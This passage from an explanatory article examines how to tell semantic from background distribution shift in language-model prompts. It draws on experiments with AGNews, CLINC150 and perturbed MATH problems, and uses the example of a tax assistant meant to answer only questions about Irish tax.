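The likelihood ratio was better when everything changed, but feature transitions were much better on AGNews. The AGNews topics share a source and a format, so this result is good evidence that feature transitions can detect changed meaning. However, they were no better than the likelihood ratio on the three sets of requests.

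Some of its mistakes on AGNews were reasonable. When business news was the permitted topic, the excluded science and technology stories that looked most familiar were mainly about technology companies' finances, such as Intel's profits. The dataset gives each story only one topic, but someone deploying a business assistant might well want it to accept these stories.

The weak result on CLINC150 matters more for the tax assistant. Shaheen and Mendelson think the autoencoder's features are too coarse to separate the dataset's many narrow intents. For the same reason, questions about Irish and Portuguese tax could activate nearly identical features.

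They did not test permitted requests in an unfamiliar form, so there is no evidence that the method would accept the slang question. A gate that rejected it would block people who write informally, even when they ask about topics the assistant is meant to cover. The paper warns that false rejections could affect some groups of users more than others.

### Changed numbers and changed logic

Lin and colleagues, who study the part of a shift that embeddings don't capture, ran an experiment close to the matched test. They used two altered versions of MATH, a collection of competition math problems. MATH-P-Simple changes surface details, such as the numbers, while MATH-P-Hard changes the reasoning a problem requires.

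The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on MATH-P-Simple and MATH-P-Hard. They then estimated its performance on each from the original problems, using several text representations to correct for the shift. The estimates were too optimistic for both, but less so for MATH-P-Simple. To explain the results, information missing from the representations would also have to be much more influential for MATH-P-Hard than for MATH-P-Simple.

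One quantity in the calculation, $\nu^2$, measures how much of the shift a representation captures. It is calculated by dividing the frequency of each kind of text in the new data by its frequency in the old, then averaging the squares of these ratios over the old data. If algebra rises from 50 to 80 per cent of problems and geometry falls from 50 to 20, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and $\nu^2$ is 1.36. If the representation didn't distinguish algebra from geometry, $\nu^2$ would be 1.

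For MATH-P-Hard, most of the representations gave values close to 1, while GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger value. A detector based on the weaker representations would probably miss the change in logic. These results are better evidence about meaning and form than the LENS results, because both altered versions start from the same problems.

Even so, the method describes whole collections and does not label a new prompt as background or semantic shift. Using it to estimate the strength of the missing information also requires correct answers for the new problems. The missing information is not necessarily semantic, since a representation that ignores capital letters misses a change in form.

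The two sets of problems also show why the choice of $g$ matters. Changing the numbers usually changes the correct answer, so MATH-P-Simple is a semantic shift if $g$ is the answer, but a background shift if $g$ is the method of solution. Similarly, changing a salary in a tax question may change the amount due, but the question is still about Irish tax.

### Choosing what has to stay the same

The distinction therefore applies to prompts only when a stated task specifies which differences matter. Classification also depends on the task, but this is harder to overlook with prompts because no label set defines the relevant differences in advance. For the tax assistant, the company could use the permitted area to decide which questions to accept, and the correct answer to check whether rewording causes mistakes.

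The company could then test a detector on 1,000 ordinary questions about Irish tax, each with a slang version and a version about another country. A detector meant to enforce the permitted area should have an AUROC near 50 per cent for the slang versions and near 100 per cent for the versions about other countries. If it scored 95 per cent on both, it would be detecting unfamiliar prompts in general, and the company could not use it to tell an informally worded question from an excluded one.

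A general-purpose assistant has no single task. Its developers can still use measures such as MAUVE to notice that prompts have changed, or withhold responses they predict will be poor, as Ren's group did. Neither use requires them to classify a shift as semantic or background, but they need to find out what changed before choosing a remedy. Training on more slang would help with the second user's question but would not teach the model Portuguese tax law.
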